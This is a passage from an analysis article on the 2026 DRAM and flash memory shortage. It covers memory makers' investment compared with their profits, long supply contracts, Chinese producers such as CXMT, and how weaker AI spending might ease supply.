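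The memory makers say demand has grown faster than they could build, that fabs are expensive and that earlier building booms ended in gluts. Micron spent $19.6 billion on plant and equipment in the nine months to May, nearly twice as much as a year earlier, and only about $1.1 billion on dividends and share buybacks. It plans to invest about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year, which began in September. SK Hynix planned to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion.

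In December 2025, Micron forecast that the industry's DRAM shipments would grow by about 20% in 2026. By June it had raised that forecast to the low to mid-20s. If memory makers had been deliberately holding back production, shipments would probably have grown more slowly than forecast.

Even so, investment has not kept up with income. Micron's net capital spending rose in dollars over the year to May but fell from 29% of revenue to 17%. SK Hynix's 40 trillion won is less than half of its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, although much of that comes from one-off gains on its stake in Kioxia. Micron also intends to return all its spare cash to shareholders over time, mainly through buybacks.

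Fear of a glut is a better reason for memory makers not to build more fabs than the cost, which is a weak excuse when profits are this high. A fab begun in 2026 might not be fully running until 2029, when AI demand could be much lower. Long contracts reduce that risk, so they may encourage makers to build. They may also make it easier for them to cut production in a slump instead of selling cheaply.

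Consumer prices could still fall, however, because the contracts' minimum prices apply only to customers who have signed. Samsung alone would still have 30–40% of its capacity to sell to others, and in a glut it might have to sell that memory very cheaply.

### What could end the shortage sooner

More memory from China could help ease the shortage. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) took 10% of the world's DRAM revenue, up from 4% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint figures that Burke and colleagues cite. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes flash, passed Kioxia, Micron and SanDisk to become one of the three largest flash makers by shipments.

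CXMT became mainland China's most valuable company when its shares began trading in Shanghai on 27 July, AFP reported. Omdia analyst James Zhao told AFP that CXMT still trailed its competitors in the most advanced technology but could benefit from the shortage of conventional DRAM. CXMT could therefore help phone and PC makers without catching up in HBM.

CXMT is probably still too small to end the shortage alone. If its share of revenue roughly matches its share of memory output, doubling its output would add about 10% to world supply, less than half the growth Micron expected from the whole industry in 2026. TechRadar reports that analysts expect Chinese DRAM production to surge through 2028 but doubts that ordinary consumers will benefit. CXMT has little reason to sell cheaply while prices are high. Herbst reports that buyers with contracts were paying $48 for a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip in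 September 2026, up from $8.70 eleven months earlier.

A fall in AI spending could ease the shortage faster, because it would free up memory that fabs already produce. Suppose data centres buy 60 of every 100 units, 40 of them under take-or-pay contracts. If they need 20 fewer, they can stop buying the 20 that aren't under contract, and supply for everyone else rises by half, from 40 to 60. The extra memory might take some months to reach gadget makers, since fabs would have to switch some wafers from HBM to ordinary DRAM.

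Investors were already worried about this in the autumn. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak. Ganglani attributed the fall to delays in data-centre construction and doubts about the returns on AI spending. The Bank of Korea estimated that South Korea's exports could be up to $100 billion lower than forecast if big American technology companies cut their spending.

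Memory makers' sales showed no such fall. SK Hynix's revenue rose by 32% in the third quarter, to a record 104.6 trillion won. Some cloud companies and server makers had switched from 96- or 128-gigabyte memory modules to 32- or 64-gigabyte ones, according to TrendForce research that Swain cites. The switch may reflect the shortage rather than weaker demand. Micron had said in June that memory per server was still growing, but slightly more slowly because its customers wanted to build as many servers as they could from a limited supply.
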